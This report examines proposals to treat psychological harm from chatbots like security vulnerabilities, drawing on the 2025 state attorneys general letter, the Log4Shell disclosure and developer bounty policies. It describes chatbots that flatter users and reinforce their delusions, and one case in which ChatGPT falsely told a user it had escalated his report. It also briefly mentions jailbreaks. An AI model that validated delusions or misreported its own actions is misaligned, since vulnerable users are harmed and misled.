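# Security-style incident disclosure for psychological harm from chatbots

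## The proposal and the harms it covers

Security-style incident disclosure means handling a harmful product failure the way software companies handle a security failure. The company accepts reports, logs the event, explains what went wrong and warns the people affected. Since late 2025, a group of US officials has asked developers of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT to do much of this for psychological harm, meaning lasting damage to a user's mental health or functioning.

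### The letter of December 2025

In a letter of 9 December, 42 US state attorneys general (2025) sent the request to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the makers of companion apps such as Replika. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under its consumer protection law. The signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) come from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The attorneys general of Texas and California did not sign. The letter gives California addresses for 11 of the 13 companies. Many of the signatories had pressed the industry before, in an August letter on child safety from 44 attorneys general, which the National Association of Attorneys General introduced in *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues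 Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025).

The December letter contains 16 numbered demands, most of them about testing, warnings, company governance and children. Demands 9 and 10 concern disclosure. Under demand 9, each company would publish timelines for detecting and responding to "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The attorneys general gave a 24-hour response to high-risk outputs as an example. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The company would keep a public log of incidents and the fixes that followed. Whenever it detected sycophantic or delusional outputs, it would publish what it had changed in its training data, evaluations and fine-tuning (the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour). It would also sort the complaints it received about sycophancy and publish summary statistics.

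Demand 10 is a single sentence stating that companies should "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" whom their chatbots have exposed to potentially harmful outputs of this sort.

None of this created a new legal duty. The attorneys general wrote that the companies "should" make the changes and asked them to confirm their commitment by 16 January 2026. Their leverage came from existing laws, which require companies to warn of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. They argued that allowing these outputs to spread might already break those laws.

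The definitions are loose. The attorneys general defined "delusional output" as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including output in which the chatbot passes for a living being. The phrase applies the word "delusional" to the software's output, whereas in psychiatry a delusion is something a patient has. Read literally, the definition covers a wrong train time. The words "potentially harmful" narrow demand 10 somewhat, but the attorneys general did not say who decides what is harmful, what counts as an incident, or whether the 24 hours run from the output or from its discovery. A company trying to comply would have to decide these questions itself.

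### Where the wording and the comparison came from

Much of the text predates the letter. On 3 November 2025, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine published a list of remedies for chatbot sycophancy through Georgetown Law (2025). Nguyen and Levine are former officials of the Federal Trade Commission, and Meyer is a former official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They were responding to a blog post in which OpenAI described its work on mental health conversations. They argued that occasional posts based on numbers the company had chosen itself were not enough, and they doubted that firms would adopt remedies that might cost them revenue.

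Item 12 of the list has the same parts as demands 9a to 9c, in the same order and almost the same words, including the 24-hour example. Item 15, on complaint statistics, reappears as demand 9d, and item 13, on telling users, is the model for demand 10. The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, although the attorneys general do not cite the list in any of their 48 footnotes.

The Georgetown Law list deals only with sycophancy. The attorneys general added "delusional" outputs almost throughout, which greatly widened the demands. They left out a proposal for public databases of AI failures, so each company would keep its own log, and anyone comparing companies or tracing one flaw across several models would have to reconcile 13 formats. They also dropped the "Flo notice" with specific examples, which Nguyen, Meyer and Levine had named as the model for user notices. The name refers to the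 message that the Federal Trade Commission required the period-tracking app Flo to send its users in 2021, after the company had shared their health data.

The attorneys general never mention cybersecurity in their letter. The comparison comes from TechCrunch, which reported in *State attorneys general warn Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, and other AI giants* (2025) that they wanted companies to treat mental health incidents as they treat cybersecurity incidents, and likened the user notices to those that follow a data breach. Storyboard18 repeated the comparison, apparently from TechCrunch, since it quotes a phrase about "delusional ideations" that is close to TechCrunch's wording and appears nowhere in the letter. The precedent the attorneys general do cite is a product-recall checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which they use to support a separate demand that companies recall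 chatbots they cannot make safe.

TechCrunch's reading is still reasonable. "Incident response" is a standard term in computer security, and a public log with a response deadline looks more like a security team's work than like a toy recall. But the comparison comes from a journalist, not from the 42 attorneys general, so it has to be judged on its merits.

### How the companies answered

The companies barely responded to the attorneys general's letter in public. Rozen (2025), in *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general*, reported for Reuters that Microsoft and Google declined to comment and that Meta and Apple did not immediately respond. Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the letter, shared the concerns, and was still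 training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to real-world support. The spokesperson's statement did not commit OpenAI to a log, a timeline or user notices. The attorneys general had also asked the companies to meet with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices. No formal reply from any of the 13 companies seems to be public, so it is unclear whether any of them met the January deadline.

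The states then used legal compulsion, at least against OpenAI. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that 42 attorneys general are behind the investigation and that its subjects include model sycophancy. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, identifies them as the same coalition that wrote in December. That may be right, but the fact that both groups number 42 is weak evidence. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reports that the Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no response. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

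In October eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and that the states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

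### The harms

The attorneys general listed deaths, a murder-suicide, hospitalisations for psychosis, domestic violence and poisonings. Some of these harms, such as the poisonings, are physical rather than psychological. The list comes largely from news reports, though the attorneys general added that many of their offices had received similar complaints. The psychological cases mostly involve reinforced delusions, mishandled suicidal crises or dependence, often in combination.

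A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against the evidence. A chatbot reinforces it when its replies confirm the belief, build on it or reassure the user that nothing is wrong. The state attorneys general quote such replies, including "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". They blame a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model toward the replies that score well. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a developer who gives those ratings too much weight ends up with a model that agrees too much. The attorneys general note that OpenAI acknowledged the safety risk after a ChatGPT update in spring 2025. They also say that the harm has reached people with no earlier vulnerability, which is hard to establish from individual stories. Psychosis also begins in people who have never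 used a chatbot, and when a transcript is full of delusional talk, the chatbot may have started the illness, sped it up or simply been in use at the time.

A user in a suicidal crisis is already in danger, and the question is whether the chatbot made things worse. It may encourage the person, discourage them from telling their family, or continue the conversation without a crisis referral, a message directing the user to a suicide hotline or similar service. The best-known allegation concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. His family claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. The lawsuit was still in progress in January 2026, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

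Dependence means relying on a chatbot so heavily, usually for company or comfort, that the rest of a person's life suffers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in a lawsuit that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot played a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented or real-life personas, and by Nolan's account the conversations were sexualised. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google, which had hired the maker's founders. In January 2026 both companies agreed in principle to settle her case and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose terms or admit liability, so the settlement left open whether the chatbot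 contributed to Sewell's death. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit, leaving 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Some of these harms are easier to log than others. A reply that endorses a delusion or encourages suicide has a date and a text. A missing crisis referral is harder to find because somebody has to notice what the chatbot did not write. Dependence may build over months of individually harmless messages, and a 24-hour response time means little when the failure did not happen at a particular time.

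Restricting a chatbot to prevent harm can also harm its users. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. Even lawyers for families suing the company told Fortune that they worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect young users who had grown dependent on their chatbots. Security engineers also worry that a patch will break something, but they seldom have to worry that users are emotionally attached to the flaw it fixes.

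### Four practices that go by one name

"Disclosure" covers at least four activities, and demands 9 and 10 mix them.

| Practice | What sets it off | Who receives it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a flaw | Someone finds a harmful tendency in a model and can reproduce it | The developer first, then other developers and the public | Getting it fixed before more users run into it |
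| Recording an incident | Someone alleges or shows that a chatbot contributed to a particular harm | A log or database open to regulators and researchers | Counting cases and spotting patterns |
| Publishing a post-mortem | The developer has investigated a failure | The public, including competitors | Explaining the cause and preventing a repeat |
| Notifying users | The developer knows whom the failure affected | Those users | Letting them seek help or reconsider what the chatbot told them |

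Suppose a model regularly tells people who ask whether they are losing their mind that asking proves they are sane. A researcher who gets that answer in eight attempts out of ten has found a flaw, even if nobody has been harmed. If a man is admitted to hospital with psychosis after a month of such conversations, that is an incident. His sister could record it without knowing anything about the model or being sure that the chatbot played any part. A full post-mortem has to come from the developer, whose staff can see how they trained the model and when the behaviour began. The notices must also come from the developer, because only it can search everyone's conversations for the same reply.

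The standard of proof therefore differs among incident records, post-mortems and notices. An allegation is enough for an incident record, provided the entry is marked as an allegation. A post-mortem based on an allegation would be worthless, and a notice based on one could frighten people for no reason.

The letter covers the categories in the table unevenly. Demand 9a is incident recording, and 9d is a count of complaints with no check on whether they are right. Demand 9c covers only the last part of a post-mortem, since the company would publish what it changed but would not have to explain what went wrong or how many people the failure reached. Demand 10 is user notification. The letter barely covers flaw disclosure by outsiders. The attorneys general did want independent researchers to be free to test models before release and publish without the company's approval, and they wanted a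 complaints channel for users that accepts anonymous reports. They did not ask for a private way for researchers to report flaws or a deadline for the developer to respond.

The practices also differ in their privacy risks. A notice to a user can refer to that user's own conversations, but a public log entry with the same detail would expose someone's personal crisis. The attorneys general do not say whether a notice should go to the family when the user has died, as in Setzer's case.

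## How security researchers and companies disclose vulnerabilities

The security industry mostly handles disclosure well, as TechCrunch's comparison with cybersecurity implies, although the system took decades to build and is now short of staff and money. It also covers a narrow class of problem. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the standard definition, which includes only weaknesses that threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could use such a weakness to read the system's data, alter it or take the system offline.

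The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the vulnerability first tells the maker privately, and the details are published on an agreed timetable, ideally with a fix ready. The Log4Shell vulnerability, which went from private report to public patch in 16 days in late 2021, shows both the normal steps and how they can go wrong.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Developers have built it into thousands of software packages, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 Apache accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data on other computers while writing a log entry. The feature did not check where the text of the entry came from. An attacker who got a chosen line into the log, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the machine fetch and run a program from the attacker's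 server.

Chen Zhaojun, an engineer on Alibaba's cloud security team, emailed Apache about the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. "I want to report a security bug," the message began, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw* (2021). The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the fullest account of what followed. It was the first investigation by the board, a panel the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents. Chen had sent a description of the problem, a pointer to the faulty code, screenshots and a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack). By 29 November, Apache's developers were reviewing code for a fix.

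Apache's developers fixed the flaw in public because Apache judged that an embargo, in which everyone involved keeps the details private until a fix is out, would be impractical for software so widely used. The developers added the repair to the public code on 5 December and posted a test version the next day. They did not yet issue an advisory, the notice where users learn what is wrong and what to install.

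On 9 December Chen wrote again to say that people were discussing the vulnerability on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, where a security company had posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board suspected someone had worked out the vulnerability from the test version, but could not confirm it. Reports of real attacks then appeared on Twitter, and Apache brought its release forward.

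Most of the remaining steps happened on 10 December. Apache published the upgrade and the identifier it had assigned, CVE-2021-44228. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the vulnerability a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks, urged everyone to upgrade and added Log4Shell to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A week later it ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with the problem within two weeks.

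One technology company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication. Five days after the leak, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second, though researchers checking for the vulnerability produced some such traffic. Researchers found four more vulnerabilities in Log4j before the end of December, so many organisations had to upgrade repeatedly. Nobody had a list of where Log4j was installed. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

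The partial secrecy before 9 December still seems to have helped. The board found only one sign that anyone had used the vulnerability before then, on 1 and 2 December, and it looked like somebody testing Chen's demonstration. The board also found, "somewhat surprisingly", that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted. But that finding is uncertain because no authoritative source tracks exploitation and most reporting is voluntary. Security specialists could name and score the vulnerability and list the fixed versions within a day, but seven months later they still could not say how much damage it had done.

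### Identifiers and records

CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public system that gives each known software vulnerability one identifier. It began in 1999, and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, runs it with funding from CISA. Several hundred organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, assign most of the identifiers, each within an agreed scope that usually covers its own products. Apache is one of them, so it could assign an identifier to a vulnerability in its own software. Cattell and colleagues explain that a reporter who disagrees with Apache's decision can appeal to MITRE. This arrangement spreads the work, but it also means that a company is often the first to judge whether its own product has a vulnerability.

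A CVE record is a short entry containing an identifier, a description, the affected product and versions, and links to further information such as the advisory. The identifier matters more than the rest of the text because it gives everyone the same name for a vulnerability. Before CVE, two security tools could list the same weakness under different names, and a customer had no easy way to tell whether one patch fixed both.

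The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a separate service that adds detail to these records. The NVD copies each new record within about an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Analysts then add a severity score, a category for the underlying programming mistake, further references and a machine-readable list of affected products. The product list takes them the longest. A company's software needs this list to compare thousands of new records with the programs the company runs.

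CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix anything on it.

### How a severity score is built

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Analysts scored Log4Shell using version 3.1, in which a person answers eight questions about the vulnerability. Four are about how hard the attack is: whether it works over the internet, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something such as click a link. The fifth is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. For the last three, the person rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

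Each choice has a fixed weight. The ease-of-attack part for Log4Shell used the most dangerous option every time:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

A "high" rating for each kind of loss has a weight of 0.56, and the formula combines the three so that the total can never exceed 1:

1 − (1 − 0.56)³ ≈ 0.915

Another formula converts that figure to an impact score of about 6.05. The two parts add up to 9.93. Because the damage could spread beyond Log4j, the analyst multiplies by 1.08, which gives 10.7, but the maximum score is 10. If the damage had stayed within Log4j, the score would have been 9.8. If a victim had also needed to click on something, it would have been 8.8.

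Under the CVSS formula, a vulnerability that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability scores 0.0, however easy the attack. A chatbot that tells a frightened user that his neighbours are spying on him would score 0.0, because it has leaked no data, corrupted no files and stayed online. Version 4, which FIRST released in 2023, replaced the formula with scores based on expert rankings but still measures the same kinds of loss.

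Scorers can disagree about the choices that go into a vulnerability's score, even though the arithmetic is exact. Three specialists working for the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two of them scoring each one independently. The two scorers made identical choices for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities, or 12 percent. That figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is, because a single difference in eight choices counts as a mismatch. Two people who agreed on each choice 77 percent of the time would match on all eight about as often. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and that it double-checks every score. Even so, one different choice can move a vulnerability down a company's repair list. Rating how badly a chatbot reply hurt someone would leave much more to judgement than answering questions about code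 with a written standard.

### Why researchers set deadlines

A company that receives a private report has little reason to hurry if the researcher will stay silent indefinitely. Fixing the problem costs money, and customers do not know they are at risk. In the 1990s, many researchers responded by immediately publishing full details on public mailing lists. This got companies' attention, but it also let attackers exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

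A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the researcher stays silent for a fixed time, then publishes whether or not the company has a fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has relayed reports to software makers since the late 1980s, adopted a default of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and many researchers have copied it. The 90-day period is a judgment about how to give most companies enough time to write and test a patch while putting pressure on slow ones. Project Zero shortens the period to seven days when attackers are already using the vulnerability, because secrecy then mainly protects the attackers.

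The clock runs from the day the company receives the report, a clear starting point that the attorneys general's 24-hour example lacks.

### From lawsuits to bounties

Companies and public agencies sometimes took researchers to court over such reports. In 2005 Cisco and the security firm Internet Security Systems sued Michael Lynn, who had just resigned from the firm, over a conference talk on how to take control of Cisco's routers. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order stopping three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in its fare cards. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, made threats of legal action credible even against people who had stolen nothing.

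Companies gradually found that they gained more from researchers' reports than from suing the researchers. Many now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which lists the products researchers may test, the methods they may use and the address for reports. Some add a bug bounty, a payment for each valid report. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995, Google and Microsoft followed between 2010 and 2013, and the Pentagon ran its own in 2016. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites research showing that bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. According to a figure it cites, 72 percent of Fortune 100 companies have a bounty programme. AI developers also have disclosure policies, though many exclude harmful chatbot replies.

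Vulnerability disclosure policies often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who report problems in good faith. The promise binds only the company that makes it. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but this does not prevent companies from suing them.

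Governments have since turned parts of this practice into law. Cattell and colleagues list US rules that require civilian agencies and many federal contractors to have disclosure policies, and EU laws that extend this requirement to critical infrastructure and software manufacturers. In July 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency, with partners in Japan, the UK and the Netherlands, issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

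In the studies that Piao and colleagues review, researchers still complain of slow replies, arguments over severity and sometimes hostility. After Log4Shell, press reports claimed that the Chinese government had punished Alibaba because Chen's team told Apache about the vulnerability before telling the authorities. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the government about this but got no answer to that question. The board worried that such a penalty would deter other researchers from reporting vulnerabilities to the software's maker first.

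### The conditions that make it work

Coordinated disclosure worked as well as it did for Log4Shell because of several facts about the software that are easy to take for granted.

Chen's demonstration worked on any vulnerable machine, so Apache and others could confirm the fault without relying on Alibaba. Flaws in a machine-learning model are harder to judge because everyone expects the model to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is almost useless, but a simple method for getting any email past the filter would be worth reporting. A single bad reply from a chatbot is similarly weak evidence, so the person reporting it has to show how often it recurs and under what conditions.

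Apache could also name the affected versions, which ran from a 2013 test release up to the fix, so customers could check whether they had one. Users of software that runs on the provider's servers, including most chatbots, generally cannot see which version they are using. Once the provider changes the software, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem. CVE identifiers for such services exist, but Cattell and colleagues describe them as rare.

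Apache could write a patch that closed the hole, even if it took more than one attempt. Fixing a model may require retraining it, changing its design or narrowing its intended use, and any of these changes can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Security advisories are also public because users have to install patches themselves. Apache could not do this for them, so it had to tell millions of strangers to upgrade. A chatbot company can update its model for every user at once, so any warning it owes them would be about conversations they have already had.

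Finally, secrecy before the patch denied attackers knowledge of a flaw they were eager to exploit, as the rush of scanning on 10 December shows. Most psychological harm from chatbots involves no attacker. Keeping a flaw quiet for 90 days does not protect a user whose delusion the chatbot has reinforced, and the user may be worse off for not knowing about it. There are exceptions, such as a phrase that reliably disables a chatbot's protections against discussing suicide. In that case, there is good reason to keep the exact wording private while the developer works on the problem.

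### Too many vulnerabilities

The number of new CVE records has more than doubled in a year. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A day later, the tracking site CVE.ICU showed 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. At mid-year, FIRST found that the volume was running more than 46 percent above its original forecast and expected roughly 66,000 records, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). CISA had already counted more than 67,000 by September.

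AI is the main cause of the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searches. Anthropic's search programme, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 of the records, so most of the increase comes from other researchers and companies searching code with AI tools.

It is less clear how much the danger has grown. VulnCheck finds that attackers consistently use about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities, so the number in use would have doubled along with the total. Google's threat researchers, who use a much narrower count, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*, The Record). Attackers are also getting faster. After an AI agent found a vulnerability in software from the company BeyondTrust, one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure and five more within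 a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. If so, every patch partly discloses the vulnerability it fixes, as Log4j's test version may have done.

NIST was falling behind well before this year's surge. Its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, and the NVD's work nearly stopped. The agency promised to clear the backlog by that September, which would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts missed the inspector general's one-weekday standard for 34 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were already using. CISA had also started a similar service, and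 the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability submitted to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). The agency now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are using and those in critical software. It shortened its queue by moving the unanalysed backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had supplied one. For many products that authority is the manufacturer, so customers no longer routinely get an independent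 score.

The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to expire. CPO Magazine reported that existing records would have stayed online but no new ones would have been added. Members of the programme's board announced a non-profit that could take over, and CISA agreed at the last minute to keep paying, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025). The extension lasted 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. The programme has continued past that date, but after more than 25 years its place in US law is still unsettled. In June, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported that a proposed amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into statute. By August,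 officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

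## Reporting a harmful chatbot behaviour to its developer

Chen Zhaojun knew whom to email about the flaw in Log4j, and the people who read the email could fix the code. Someone who wants to report that a chatbot is feeding a delusion is usually in a worse position. The large AI developers pay for reports of stolen data and hijacked accounts, but they mostly direct complaints about what their models write to feedback forms and separate mailboxes. One user's attempt to report such a case in 2025 went badly.

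### Allan Brooks tries to file a report

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years when, in May 2025, he asked it about pi. The answer led to a long discussion of mathematics and reality, in which ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new framework, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026). Within three weeks he believed he had discovered a formula on which the future of the world depended, according to Longreads's summary of the New York Times's account.

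Brooks eventually realised that the discovery was worthless, although the model, GPT-4o, still insisted that it was real. He told ChatGPT that he needed to report what had happened to OpenAI, and it promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation of about a million words, found that ChatGPT then falsely told Brooks several times that the company's safety teams had his case (Fortune, 2025). TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot file such reports.

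Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team himself. He described the psychological harm and included excerpts from the conversation, but got generic replies about personalisation settings, according to the blog of the agency Winsome Marketing. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* adds that he reached a human after the automated messages. These accounts all rely on Adler's analysis, so they do not confirm one another. OpenAI's admission about the missing reporting function is the best-supported part of the story.

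Brooks is now suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. His lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project allege that he had no history of mental illness and that GPT-4o's design caused his crisis. The reporting channel failed whether or not these allegations are true, because Brooks had a transcript that OpenAI's safety staff would have wanted to read, and he did what a company could reasonably expect of a user.

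The false confirmation was arguably worse than having no reporting channel, because a person who believes a safety team is already reviewing the case has little reason to look for another way to report it. The flaw is also unusually easy to test, since anyone can ask a chatbot to escalate a conversation and compare the reply with what the software can do. Developers could fix it by having the chatbot link to a real form, or at least state that it cannot send a report.

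### What the developers' policies accept

Brooks complained as a customer, whereas a professional researcher would normally look for a disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues collected the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 96 (36 percent) had no public channel for reporting flaws. Another 40 percent paid bounties. Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI problems.

Among the companies that did mention AI, nine had policies that accepted reports of AI flaws that gave access to other people's data, and none excluded them. For harmful or insecure output, ten accepted reports and twelve refused them. "Harmful output" is a broad category that can include a rude reply, so even the ten might not accept a report that a chatbot reinforced a user's delusion. The researchers estimate that about 5 percent of all the companies accept reports on content safety, which covers problems such as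 toxic or misleading text. Such problems make up 41 percent of the public incidents in their comparison, though that share depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

OpenAI has excluded model behaviour from its security bounty since the programme began in 2023. It explained then that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. In November 2025 it published rules for assigning CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products (OpenAI, 2025). The rules also exclude model behaviour and content, which OpenAI asks people to report through "dedicated channels". It also said it would generally not reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT's models run.

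In March OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. The listed categories are AI agents that attackers hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account controls. None of them covers delusions, suicidal crises or dependence, so a report like Brooks's would not fit. A researcher could still try a clause under which OpenAI may reward, case by case, flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition may be hard to meet, because OpenAI said in 2023 that model safety issues lack discrete fixes.

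Anthropic's public bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, also excludes anything to do with "model content and responses". It gives a separate email address for safety issues and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists another address where users can report safety concerns. The company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the bounty policy, but the promise concerns vulnerabilities, so a researcher who poses as a delusional user to test the model's replies cannot be sure that it applies.

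Google launched an AI bounty in October 2025, offering up to $20,000 but excluding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and "alignment issues". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google instead asks people to use each product's feedback function. Meta is among the nine companies that Piao and colleagues rate as most supportive of AI reports, but in 2025 it excluded results that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

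Both OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports about what their models write. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety test to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). So the companies can run a bounty for harmful text when they have defined the harm and written a test for it, but they have not done this publicly for psychological harm.

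Piao and colleagues quote one of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense in security, where a person who tricks a chatbot into swearing has harmed nobody else. The reasoning fails for psychological harm, because the person hurt is the user in the session.

There is a fair argument for keeping reports of psychological harm out of bounty programmes. Harmful replies are easy to produce and hard to judge, and a cash reward would attract thousands of screenshots. Piao and colleagues recommend a dedicated reporting route, monitoring of trends, and enough data sharing for outsiders to study the harm, but they do not ask companies to pay for content reports. Payment is only part of what security researchers get, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, and they credit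 the researcher if asked and coordinate publication. They could do the same for reports of psychological harm without paying anyone.

### Proposals for a wider system

Two groups of researchers have designed reporting systems for AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. Cattell and colleagues first define what counts as a flaw. They would judge each AI system against its own documentation, rather than use one definition for everybody as CVE does in security. A flaw would then be unexpected behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope.

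That documentation would be an extended model card, a public description of what an AI system is for. Under "intent", the developer would state the system's purpose and give measurable targets, such as the paper's example of a 0.001 false-alarm rate for a malware detector. Under "scope", the developer would list known problems that it does not expect to fix within the next year, and nobody could report those as new flaws.

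A chatbot's model card might state that the chatbot is intended not to confirm delusional beliefs, with a target of fewer than one failure in 1,000 test conversations. A researcher who measured a much higher rate would then have a valid report, which the developer could not dismiss as a matter of taste. This approach is weak because the developer writes the card. If a company promises nothing about delusions, a researcher cannot report a broken promise, and the developer of a companion app could describe staying in character as intended behaviour. The developer could also list poor performance in long conversations as a known problem and leave it unfixed for years. Listing it would at least warn users, though few people read model cards.

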